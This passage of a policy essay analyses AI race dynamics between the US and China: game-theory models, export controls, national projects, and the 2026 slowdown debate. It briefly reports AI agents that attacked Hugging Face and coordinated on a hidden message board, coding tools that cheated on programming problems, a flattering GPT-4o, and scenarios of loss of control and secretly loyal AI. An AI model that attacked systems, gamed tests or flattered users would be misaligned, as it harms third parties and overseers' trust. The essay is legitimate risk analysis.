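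The two papers are therefore compatible. The RAND paper allows for either game, and Katzke and Futerman think the danger is large enough to determine which one applies. They infer this from what people who want to race believe. A superintelligence that could defeat a superpower's armed forces could also defeat its owner if it escaped control. It would probably give its owner such an advantage only if it improved very fast, which would leave the least time to work out how to control it. They add that a race could lead to war, and that whoever controlled the winning AI could overthrow democracy at home.

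Cooperation in a trust dilemma still requires some trust, and the payoffs determine how much. In Katzke and Futerman's table, a country that thinks its rival will cooperate with probability q has an expected payoff of 10q from cooperating and 2q + (1 − q) from defecting. Cooperating is better if q is above 1/9, or about 11%. In the RAND example with c at 30, the required probability is 16 ÷ 30, or about 53%. Katzke and Futerman correctly argue that checks on a rival's compliance need not be perfect, but 11% confidence is much easier to reach than 53%.

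In another, even more demanding example from their paper, the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't. It considers a Chinese superintelligence as bad as a loss of control, so it builds. To hold back, it would need to be more than 90% sure that China would too. Rendall and colleagues quote a similar warning from Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative was to fall behind.

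*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an online essay, calculates the chance of catastrophe at which the game changes. Let W be the value of winning, D the harm from losing control, and q the chance that the winner loses control. If nobody builds superintelligence, nothing changes. Building it alone is then better than joint restraint only if

(1 − q)W > qD, or q < W ÷ (W + D).

If losing control is as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 50%. If it is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. The essay notes that Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more. By their own estimates, then, an agreement could be stable as long as they think losing control is more than nine times as bad as winning is good. One reader objected that powerful people may not think this way. Someone who expects superintelligence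 to save them from ageing could value winning very highly.

I think the trust dilemma better describes the situation for anyone who takes loss of control seriously. But leaders who put the risk at one in a thousand would be in a prisoner's dilemma unless they thought a loss of control was at least 999 times as bad as winning was good. If one government sees a trust dilemma and another sees a prisoner's dilemma, the second will see an opportunity to cheat on a treaty that the first considers stable.

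### Races that last for years

AGI development is not a single decision, so Abraham and colleagues also let the game repeat until somebody succeeds. Let p be the chance that nobody reaches AGI in a given round. Let C be what a country earns in that round if both hold back, and F what it earns if it accelerates alone. If both countries choose one pace and keep to it, joint restraint is stable when

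((1 − p) ÷ p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < C − F.

With c at 10, the second bracket is 16 − 10 = 6. For restraint to last, a country must earn at least 0.67 more per round by holding back than by accelerating if p is 0.9, and at least 6 more if p is 0.5. So in a prisoner's dilemma, restraint becomes harder to sustain as AGI gets closer. It may already be hard to sustain, because customers pay for better models now, which probably makes F larger than C.

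When c is 30, the bracket is −14 and the effect reverses. A country will then give up as much as 1.6 per round to preserve restraint if p is 0.9, and as much as 14 if p is 0.5. A government that saw AGI as imminent and very dangerous would have more reason to hold back than one that saw it as distant. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) reaches a compatible result with different games, in which risks that accumulate over time could create the conditions for cooperation.

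Countries can also agree that if one cheats, the other will permanently accelerate its AI development. This threat can make restraint stable even when cheating would bring a short-term advantage, but only if each country can detect the other's cheating.

All these results assume that the danger is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. If the danger is greater when both do, as seems likely, a country would have less reason to follow a rival that had already started.

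### Does speed lead to cut corners?

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, thinks the real AI race already looks much like Armstrong and colleagues' model. In the Perry World House and RAND collection, he argues that competition makes AI companies cut corners on safety and security, and that the consequences will grow as AI systems become more capable. He argues that armed forces will face the same pressure, because being much more cautious than other states would come to seem intolerable.

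Some of the evidence concerns testing. Companies used to hold finished models back for many months. OpenAI, for example, finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. By 2025, companies typically reported that outside testers had a few days or weeks. Better testing methods could explain part of the change, but Brundage argues that those methods should then have caught more faults before release. In April 2025 OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o because it flattered users too much, and Anthropic's Claude Code and other coding tools reportedly cheated on programming problems.

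The companies' own policies are stronger evidence. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each said in 2025 that they might relax their safeguards if others did so. The teams in the model behave in almost exactly this way, although a written policy does not prove that a company has acted on it.

The Hugging Face attack partly fits this account, since OpenAI ran those tests without using monitors it already had. It is less clear that competition was the cause. UK AISI, which has no product to sell and had good reason to be careful, also had a security incident that summer. Ordinary carelessness and the difficulty of the work seem to explain a good deal of what went wrong. There are too few companies at the frontier to test this properly by comparing those under more and less competitive pressure.

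Competition can also weaken the rules on companies. Rendall and colleagues note that opponents of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, cite the risk of falling behind competitors. If the rules were weakened, a company that wanted to be careful would lack both the time and a law that held its rivals to the same standard.

### Does a lead buy time for safety?

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner accepts that a close race is dangerous and concludes that the United States should try to get far ahead. A country with a two-year lead could spend six months on safety during an intelligence explosion, or devote much of its computing power to alignment, while a two-month lead would leave no margin for safety. Aschenbrenner doubts that a treaty could provide that margin instead, because any government that took superintelligence seriously would also see how much it could gain by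 being the first to break out of the treaty.

The model supports part of this, since a larger Δ allows more safety. But a bigger lead helps only if the leader uses it for safety, and Rendall and colleagues say the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned. The lead also has to be over the nearest competitor. The top American companies are much closer to one another than to the best Chinese developers, so a company that paused for six months would lose its place to another American company long before China caught up. To use America's lead the way Aschenbrenner wants, the companies would have to merge or agree to slow down together, or the government would have to make them.

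A country that pursues a lead in AI can also create the close race it meant to avoid. *Against Aschenbrenner* argues that treating superintelligence as a matter of national survival makes the dangerous world Aschenbrenner describes more likely. If China responds to an American sprint with its own, both countries could end up developing AI faster with the same gap between them.

OpenAI did give up some time for safety in 2026, when it paused some of its training after the attack on Hugging Face. This suggests that a company near the front can manage a short pause. But OpenAI paused only after the damage was done, and acting on the earlier warnings would have set it back much less. A lead might be of little use against a superintelligence if whoever has it waits for the first disaster before using any of that time for safety.

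### Would a faster race be safer?

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell, argues in the Perry World House and RAND collection that the most dangerous time is the long period before AGI arrives, when governments cannot tell what capabilities their rivals have or how they intend to use them. Similar uncertainty helped produce crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962. In her view, reaching AGI sooner would shorten this period, and AGI could then help governments simulate crises and see how a rival might interpret a blockade or a sanction.

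The argument depends on how the risk of war compares with the risk of an accident. Suppose ambiguity creates a 1% chance of a major war each year. If moving faster shortened the ambiguous period from 20 years to five, the total chance of war would fall from about 18% to about 5%. Moving faster would then be worthwhile if it raised the chance of an equally bad accident by less than about 13 percentage points. Nobody has reliable figures for either risk, but the example shows that Kreps could be right about ambiguity and still wrong about speed.

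Kreps also put full AGI 15 to 30 years away. In the same collection, Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. Progress in 2026 makes Kreps's estimate look too long. If AGI is only a few years away, accelerating can remove much less ambiguity, while the work of making AGI safe is still unfinished.

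Kreps's proposal also requires moderate transparency, meaning that governments can follow their rivals' test results and use of computing power. The collection's editors ask whether competitive pressure would make such openness less likely. So far companies have been fairly open about accidents, but within limits. For example, OpenAI restricted what outsiders could see and publish about the Hugging Face attack, and an army would probably share less.

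Even good information could make an accident more likely. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams take the fewest risks when they know nothing about anyone's capability. Kreps wants rivals to know much more, but is worried about a different disaster. Better information could prevent a war that begins with a misjudgment, but two developers could also learn from it that they are close enough for one of them to win by cutting corners. Sharing information about safety, such as test results and near misses, might help more than sharing information about who is ahead.

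### Are governments racing at all?

American officials talk as if they are in a race. In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. The White House called its 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's claim, reported in September 2026, that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

American policy is less consistent. The administration has allowed Nvidia to ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which would be odd if it were racing China to superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman also distinguish such a race from the more common aim of keeping a general technological lead over China. A government can want its companies to sell the best AI without trying to build superintelligence first.

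Ó hÉigeartaigh argues in *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* that American companies are racing towards AGI, while China's strategy puts long-term development first. Rendall and colleagues quote another work of his, which describes the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence as "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which draws on research he co-wrote, traces the story through newspaper advertisements, industry papers and congressional hearings. For example, the investor Marc Andreessen used the threat of Chinese dominance to argue against AI safety regulation in an essay.

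Companies gain from this story because it gives governments a reason to subsidise them and leave them unregulated, but it could still be true. Anthropic also argues that democracies must stay ahead, warning that authoritarian governments could otherwise shape the rules for AI and use the best models to automate repression. That would be a serious danger even if China took the lead by selling good products and never tried to build superintelligence.

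Chinese official texts mostly support Ó hÉigeartaigh. The 2017 national AI plan aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and the 2025 "AI Plus" policy set targets for using AI throughout the economy. Neither sets a goal of reaching superintelligence before the United States. Rendall and colleagues add that they do not yet see the secrecy and technology controls that characterised the nuclear arms race.

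Some Chinese companies are more explicit. DeepSeek's founder has said that the company's goal is AGI, and in September 2025 the chief executive of Alibaba described superintelligence as the ultimate aim. The Chinese government could adopt these goals quickly, or may already support them in secret. Public documents can show what the Communist Party wants officials to work on, but they are poor evidence about a secret programme.

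Chinese official writing also now expresses more concern about losing control of AI. Xi Jinping has mentioned the risk in a speech, according to the online essay on the prisoner's dilemma. In November 2026 an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. The journal's main readers are party officials, so this warning is harder to dismiss as diplomacy than a speech at an international summit.

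China may not hold back despite the *Qiushi* essay, since American executives have issued similar warnings for years while building more powerful systems. But if Chinese leaders share the essay's view, they believe that c in Abraham and colleagues' model is large, which makes joint restraint more attractive to them. American talk of winning makes it less attractive, because it suggests that the United States will accelerate no matter what China does.

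The race in 2026 is therefore mainly between companies, and it is uncertain whether a race between governments would be more dangerous. Governments might merge their companies into national projects, leaving fewer teams, but they would probably mind losing to each other much more than the companies do. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when every team's capability is public, the chance of disaster is 67% both for five teams with an enmity of 0.5 and for two teams with an enmity of 1.

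## Are these the two consequences that matter most?

Shifts in relative power and accidental disasters don't cover every danger from advanced AI. A terrorist who used AI to make a deadly virus would deliberately kill many people without changing which countries are powerful. A president could also use AI to end democracy at home, or a society could give up things it values to keep up with its rivals. Some writers think dangers like these matter more than shifts in power between countries, and a few rank them alongside loss of control.

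### Misuse

In the Perry World House and RAND collection, Fearon expects the worst effects of AGI on security to come from individuals and small groups. He worries most about biological and chemical weapons. He writes that if AI let anyone design and release a deadly, infectious pathogen, more than one of the world's 8 billion people would try.

Governments have reasons not to use biological weapons, including the fear of retaliation and of infecting their own people. A lone attacker may not care about either. Suppose one person in ten million would release a pathogen if they knew how to make one. The expected number of attackers is 0.001 if only 10,000 specialists know how, but rises to ten if AI teaches 100 million people.

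So far AI has mostly helped attackers with planning. A chatbot can answer questions, which a bomb-making manual can't, and using one avoids the risk that a human accomplice is an informant. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* cites several attacks and plots in 2025 whose planners used AI, including the Cybertruck bombing in Las Vegas, but finds little evidence that AI made the attacks or plots more effective. An attacker still has to get the materials, build the weapon and avoid detection. On biological weapons, a RAND study from January 2024 found that language models did not significantly improve attack plans, while another from December 2025 found that newer models could guide users through the technical steps. The two studies used different methods, but the later one is probably the better guide to today's models.

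Fearon also worries about what he calls mass subversion, in which AI makes propaganda so effective that people stop trusting each other and governments can no longer get much done. He expects more division, and thinks it fanciful that AI could persuade nearly everyone of the same thing.

His ranking challenges the importance of only one of the two consequences. He puts misuse above shifts in power because he expects nuclear deterrence to survive, but says he has no considered view on AI systems that threaten security on their own. Someone could therefore accept his whole argument and still think loss of control is the greatest danger.

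### Seizing power inside a country

AI could shift power within countries as well as between them. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar point out that even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to obey. AI that did their jobs would remove that check.

A head of state could deploy robot soldiers that obeyed only him. The chief executive of an AI company could order its systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him, and each generation would pass on that loyalty until it reached the AI that ran the army. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to plan a coup, design weapons or hack military systems. They might not need to control the whole army, since some past coups succeeded with a few battalions.

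Preventing loss of control over AI would not prevent a coup, because a perfectly obedient system would obey the plotters too. A coup could also make a shift in power between countries much worse. Forethought warns that if one country's AI gave it dominance over all the others, whoever seized that country could effectively rule the world.

AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), a podcast interview, suggests that the risk of such coups could be about as important as misaligned AI. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* ranks the wider problem among the most pressing in the world, despite great uncertainty about its scope. Qureshi, introducing an interview with Hadshar, describes a less overt version in which elections continue but no longer matter.

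*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) objects that concentrated power is not a catastrophe by itself. Anyone who predicts one also has to explain how the power becomes harmful and why people cannot correct it. Forethought's explanation is that strikes and disobedience achieve little once machines can replace the people who take part. But this requires AI far more capable than that of 2025, and armies that deploy it without proper safeguards. Forethought thinks precautions could reduce the risk to very low levels if work on them begins early enough.

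Most coups would also fall short of a global disaster. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* uses the term "extreme risk" for severe, lasting disempowerment of most of the world's people. A coup in a small country would not come close to that, but one in the country with the most advanced AI might.

### Structural risk

In March 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Commentators first blamed its vision system, but investigators found that the car had detected her early enough to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than its competitors. They were under pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit.

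Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, use this crash to argue that sorting AI's dangers into accidents and misuse misses the incentives behind them, which they call structural. A technology can do harm by changing people's incentives even when it works as intended and nobody misuses it. Before the First World War, for example, interlocking railway timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. Some historians think this helped turn a crisis into a world war, though others disagree. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare such cases to an avalanche, where asking why the slope was so steep may be more useful than asking who triggered the slide.

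Incentives help explain both consequences, including fears about a second strike and the tests that companies skip in a race. Whittlestone, in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, therefore describes structure as a way of looking at any risk. On that view, it makes no sense to ask what share of AI's danger is structural. Whittlestone's co-author later went further and doubted that it was useful to sort risks by ill intent, incompetence or bad incentives, since all three are often involved.

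Looking at incentives reveals some harms that these two consequences don't cover. AI makes surveillance cheaper, which can erode privacy, and it may favour large companies enough to create monopolies.

The word "accident" is also too broad. A discussion under *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* points out that much of the risk may come from negligence, which is neither malicious nor entirely innocent. Accidental disaster includes negligence, but this groups engineers who could not have known about a fault with engineers who ignored one. OpenAI missed several warnings before its agents attacked Hugging Face, so calling that attack an accident leaves out part of the explanation.

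### Value erosion

Dafoe argues that competition can erode other things people value the same way it erodes safety. If a country can get ahead by giving up some privacy or equality, its rivals have to do the same or fall behind.

Suppose two countries have economies of the same size. One lets AI take over its courts and ministries and grows by 3% a year, while the other keeps people in charge and grows by 2%. After 50 years, the second country's economy would be about 61% as large as the first's. Its government might then let AI take over too in order to catch up, even if its citizens would rather it didn't. Dafoe fears that competition could eventually lead humanity to adopt whatever competes best, whether or not it is good for anyone.

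This overlaps with loss of control. Whittlestone describes scenarios in which competent, well-meaning people gradually hand control to AI systems because they have no other way to stay competitive. They could then be unable to take that control back, even though no system had malfunctioned or escaped.

The last two centuries offer some reassurance. Dafoe thinks technological change has mostly been good for workers and liberal institutions, but suggests this may have been because industry and armies needed them, which could change. Countries can also put some values ahead of growth. Many European countries have chosen shorter working hours than the United States, and competition has not forced them to give these up. Value erosion is hard to test because it could take generations and people disagree about which changes are losses.

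### How the classifications compare

In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) described five dangers to a Senate subcommittee, based on work with Joel Predd at RAND. AGI could suddenly produce a decisive weapon, shift the global balance of power, teach non-experts to make dangerous weapons, or become an independent actor. The race to build it could also make the world less stable.

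| Danger | Dafoe's four clusters | Mitre's five problems | Accident, misuse or structure | The two consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A country gains a decisive lead | Great-power war | Decisive weapon; balance of power | Structure | Power shift |
| War by mistake | Great-power war | Instability | Accident or structure | Accidental disaster |
| Loss of control | Control, alignment and political order | Independent actor | Accident or structure | Accidental disaster |
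| A terrorist makes a weapon with AI | No clear place | Non-experts with weapons | Misuse | Left out |
| A coup using AI | Authoritarianism; political order | Left out | Misuse | Left out |
| Value erosion | Value erosion | Left out | Structure | Left out |

The longer lists have gaps too. Dafoe has no cluster for terrorism, and Mitre, who was addressing people responsible for national defence, does not mention coups.

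Leaving out a danger can change which policy looks best. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, list loss of control, misuse, war and authoritarian lock-in, and rate each under several possible futures:

| Future | Loss of control | War | Misuse | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American national AI project | High | High | Low | High |
| Private development with light regulation | High | Medium | High | Medium |

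Private development looks better than a national project if only loss of control and war are considered. The choice is less clear once misuse counts too, because a national project would keep dangerous models away from terrorists. The ratings are the judgements of two researchers who favour an international halt to frontier AI, so the ratings are more useful as an illustration than as evidence. NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025) reports a similar warning from Mitre that progress on one of his five problems could make another worse.

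Focusing on shifts in relative power and the risk of accidental disaster is most useful for explaining why governments might rush to build something that could kill their own citizens. Adding terrorism or coups would not change that explanation much. But these two consequences would be a poor checklist for a government deciding which dangers to spend money on, because it could address both and still do nothing about engineered pandemics.

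### Wars among lesser powers

Most research on AI and war is about conflict between great powers. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (August 2026), Kristina Kempkey, Seán Boddy and Catherine Ge-Wang ask whether this focus is a mistake. Their null hypothesis is that all other wars, including civil and proxy wars, are a much smaller source of catastrophic risk. The alternative is that these wars are within a factor of ten of great-power war in importance. They consider whether these wars make great-power war more likely, and whether they increase the harm from catastrophic terrorism and from loss of control.

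For the first two questions, they break the risk into factors that multiply together. They then use history and published research to judge whether each factor is likely to rise as AI improves. For example, the risk that smaller wars escalate directly into a great-power war is

number of smaller wars × share that draw in rival great powers × chance of escalation × (1 − chance that diplomacy stops it).

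The numbers in this example are invented. With ten such wars a year, a 30% share, a 5% chance of escalation and diplomacy that works 90% of the time, the risk is 10 × 0.3 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.015, or about 1.5% a year. If AI-made disinformation and faster weapons reduced diplomacy's success rate to 80%, the risk would double.

The Cold War is a difficult case for the paper's argument, because it included dozens of proxy wars and none led to direct war between the superpowers. "Advanced AI and the Power of Nations" replies that the danger was high and that diplomacy contained it, sometimes barely. Its evidence includes 1,152 moderately serious false alarms from American warning systems between 1977 and 1984. But these alarms show that the nuclear standoff was dangerous, not that proxy wars were. The Cold War record is still consistent with a modest risk from proxy wars. If there were 50 independent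 proxy wars, each with a 6% chance of escalating, the chance that none would escalate is only about 5%. If each had a 2% chance, it is about 36%.

Several current conflicts could draw in great powers. Opposing great powers now back India and Pakistan, and at least six outside states support one side or another in Sudan's civil war. The war in Ukraine has become a testing ground for military AI. One Ukrainian system flags about 12,000 Russian targets a week. China, Russia, Iran and North Korea share what they learn from the fighting. Kempkey and her colleagues are nearly certain that such wars speed up the development of military AI. They leave open whether this makes great-power war more likely, partly because cheap drones may help defenders more than attackers.

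On terrorism, they think fighters can learn practical skills in a war zone that no chatbot can teach. Mexican cartels went from five drone attacks in 2020 to 233 in 2022, and cartel members later reportedly joined Ukraine's foreign legion to train with drones. The reported training came too late to explain most of that growth, and fighters have so far brought home human skills, not AI. The argument about loss of control is the most speculative. A government fighting for survival might deploy barely tested AI, or it might avoid systems it could not trust.

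They conclude that the null hypothesis is poorly supported for great-power war and terrorism, and that loss of control needs more study. But their ratings cover only whether a risk would rise. A risk that is very likely to rise might rise only slightly, so the ratings cannot show that smaller wars come within a factor of ten of great-power war. They accept this and do not estimate the ratio. Their work is a good reason to study smaller wars as possible causes of both consequences, but it doesn't show that the usual focus on great powers is wrong.

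### Do these dangers distract from present harms?

A 2023 editorial in *Nature* was headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". AI already makes biased decisions about people, spreads false information and helps governments watch their citizens. These harms have victims now, while a war over superintelligence may never happen, and focusing on that war leaves less attention for the present harms.

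The case for putting extreme risks first often relies on multiplying a small probability by an enormous harm. Hinton's lower estimate of a 10% chance of extinction implies 800 million expected deaths in a world of 8 billion people. LeCun's estimate of less than 0.01% implies fewer than 800,000. The result depends so heavily on whose estimate is used that it is a weak basis for neglecting people whom AI is harming now.

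Dafoe replies that the two concerns need not compete, because much of the work on them overlaps. For instance, outside testing and a duty to report accidents could help catch both a biased hiring system and an agent that breaks into other companies' computers. Dafoe recommends prioritizing solutions to today's problems that will still be useful against extreme ones.

This reply is a good one for accidents, especially since the incidents of 2026 made AI that oversteps its instructions a present problem. It is weaker for shifts in power. Hiding nuclear submarines better does not help someone wrongly refused a loan by an algorithm, so governments still have to choose how much to spend on each problem.

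### What the public thinks

Ordinary people do not seem to divide AI's dangers into these two either. In June 2018, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults about 13 problems that AI might cause, including an arms race with China and the failure of critical AI systems. People gave the highest priority to privacy, surveillance, cyberattacks and online manipulation, most of which are forms of misuse.

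For *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024), Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues asked 400 registered American voters and 120 AI experts about 18 dangers, including accidents and geopolitical dangers such as great-power war. Voters thought the dangers were more likely and more harmful than the experts did, and the gap in expected harm was especially large for misuse. Both groups considered existential disasters less likely than economic or ethical harms but much more damaging. More than half of each group wanted international bodies to manage the risks, while only about 26% of voters and 15% of experts would leave this to technology companies.

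The expert sample is weak because only 120 of the 8,000 researchers Gruetzemacher and colleagues emailed agreed to take part. A random sample of 400 voters would have a margin of error of about five percentage points. Asking about great-power war is also different from asking whether AI will change which nations are powerful. Both surveys came before the incidents of 2026, which may have made people more worried about accidents.

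## Which policies lower one danger and raise the other?

Most policies that change how fast a country develops AI lower one danger and raise the other. If American companies slow down to make their systems safer, China narrows the American lead. If the United States holds China back, it protects its lead but gives China more reason to take risks. A verified international limit and shared safety research come closest to lowering both dangers, though each could backfire.

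| Policy | Danger from power shifts | Danger of accidental disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls | Protect the American lead, but make China fear falling behind | Lower if the leader spends its lead on safety, higher if rivalry gets worse |
| Single national project | Higher, because it looks like a bid for dominance | Lower if the project can stop, higher if it cannot |
| Unilateral slowdown | Higher for the country that slows down | Lower |
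| Verified international limit | Lower until somebody breaks out | Lower |
| Shared safety research | Slightly higher for the leader | Lower, unless it encourages racing |
| Cartel of states and companies | Lower among members, higher for outsiders | Fewer misreadings, but little effect on loss of control |

### Chip export controls

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Chinese companies could still rent such chips in other countries' data centres, but a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts this too. Sellers now need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Most buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and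 Thailand also need licences, because American officials fear chips sent there will end up in China.

"Significant" has a numerical definition. The government multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, scores about 1,979 × 8, or 15,800. The threshold is 12 million, so it equals

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips.

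The largest AI clusters have hundreds of thousands of chips, so a Chinese company could not train a leading model within this limit. Linked data centres count as one, which makes it harder to get around the limit by renting a few hundred chips in each of many places.

The earlier controls have probably slowed China down, but it is hard to tell by how much, because nobody can observe how far it would have got without them. An article in Lawfare, an American publication on national security, calls them a cautionary tale, because the gap between American and Chinese models narrowed while they were in force. It cites data from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many companies' models. Chinese models handled less than 2% of its traffic in late 2024, but about 61% of the traffic among its top models in 2026. These figures mostly show that Chinese models are cheap and popular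 with one service's customers. Chan testified in April 2026 that China's best models still trailed America's by several months or more, and that Chinese laboratories were short of computing power. He blamed export controls, but also a lack of money. Alibaba planned to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone.

The effect of export controls on accidents depends on how China reacts. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader can maintain a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity between competitors. A lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5 therefore allow a safety level of 0.6. If export controls raise the lead to 0.4 and enmity stays the same, the safety level can rise to 0.8. But if they also raise enmity to 0.8, the safety level falls to 0.5, making the race more dangerous than it was without the controls.

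Anthropic describes two scenarios for 2028. In one, tighter controls have given democracies a commanding lead, and in the other, China is close behind. The first leaves more room for caution, but it would also give China more reason to fear domination and to attack or sabotage American AI.

### A single national project

StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, reproduces Amodei's estimate that the gap between one American developer and the next seldom exceeds a few months, and that their lead over Chinese models is seldom longer than 6 to 12 months. If the government merged the American companies, the new project's nearest competitor would be Chinese, and its lead would grow from a few months to as much as a year. It could spend some of that time on safety.

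*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes how to design such a project so that it can stop. Congress would give a board of technical experts the power to refuse new training runs. Engineers as well as leaders could call an emergency pause, and developers would have to show that a system was safe before moving to the next stage. Warnings would also have to travel quickly. One model is CRITIC, an American system for urgent intelligence. In its first year, it cut the time such messages took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour. At OpenAI in 2026, by contrast, nearly two months passed between the first sighting of the agents' message board and the security alarm.

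A board with the power to stop the project might not use it, because the government would have created the project to beat China. Whenever someone proposed a pause, others would ask what China was doing in the meantime. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that racing might be the wrong strategy and wants the project's leaders to keep the option of diplomacy, but does not argue for or against creating the project.

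Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND finding that companies may be unable to protect their models from determined governments without state help. A national project could provide that help, making it less likely that a dangerous system would be stolen and end up with someone careless. But the secrecy needed to protect the models would also prevent China from seeing how far the project had got, and Chinese leaders might then assume it was far ahead.

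### The slowdown debate of 2026

A company or country can also slow down by itself. In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, which had 1,386 signatories by September. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. It argued that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the means to slow down together do not exist.

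That September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and gave two reasons for slowing the improvement of AI. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. He also thought that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents like those that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

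Amodei proposed three steps. First, companies would let outside evaluators work inside them with nearly the same access as employees. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Third, democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Amodei said a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models then were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous ones. He now thinks an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk.

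Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favourably. The Trump White House pushed back, according to Goertzel (2026), in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”*.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) sets out principles for a law. Companies would have to assess the risks of each new frontier model, and the government could block its training or release. It also proposes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much more capable new model to improve later ones.

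Anthropic took some steps without waiting for a law. It delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It said it would wait 14 days before using new frontier models for capabilities research. It was also moving more than 100 staff to safety work (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*).

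### How much time would a slowdown buy?

Amodei called a six-week delay to a training run "very substantial", but the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The delay does little because Anthropic's other research continues while the run is on hold.

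A waiting period would apply to each new model, so the delays would add up. The group estimates that a 14-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the automation of research by about two months and that of white-collar work by three and a half to five months. All these estimates are very uncertain, and those for the longer wait assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers even small improvements.

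Counting days also leaves out how Anthropic uses them. The company said it needed the time to improve the model's alignment and protect it from theft, and that work could be worth more than the delay itself.

People who fear a Chinese lead object to any slowdown. In June, before the debate began, Feith (2026) made the general case to the Senate Banking Committee that America must win the AI race with China. Amodei partly agrees. He rejects a pause because he does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first, and he wants to keep export controls.

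Others think his proposals are too weak. Lifland expects that making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower progress, far longer than America's lead over China, so he thinks a domestic slowdown cannot be enough. The AI Futures Project would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused and seemed determined to race, American companies would resume, but as slowly as they could without losing.

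These two objections cannot both apply to Anthropic's six weeks. If the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by three days, it is too short to do much for safety, and it also helps China little because it uses up less than 2% of a six-month lead. A 90-day waiting period could help China much more, because a delay of three and a half to five months could use up about 30% to 80% of a lead of 6 to 12 months, unless Chinese developers also slowed down because they had fewer new American models to copy. Safety and relative power therefore conflict seriously only when a slowdown is long enough to do much for safety.

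A company that slows down alone can also lose its place to an American competitor, which is a good reason to prefer a law that covers every company. Much of Amodei's approach still relies on companies volunteering. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial incentives make AI more dangerous but doubts that the industry can restrain itself. Amodei used bank supervisors as a comparison, and in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf points out that they matter because the government can punish the bank. Anthropic's evaluators had no such power behind them in September. The law Amodei proposed in November would answer part of this criticism if Congress passed it.

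### What governments have agreed

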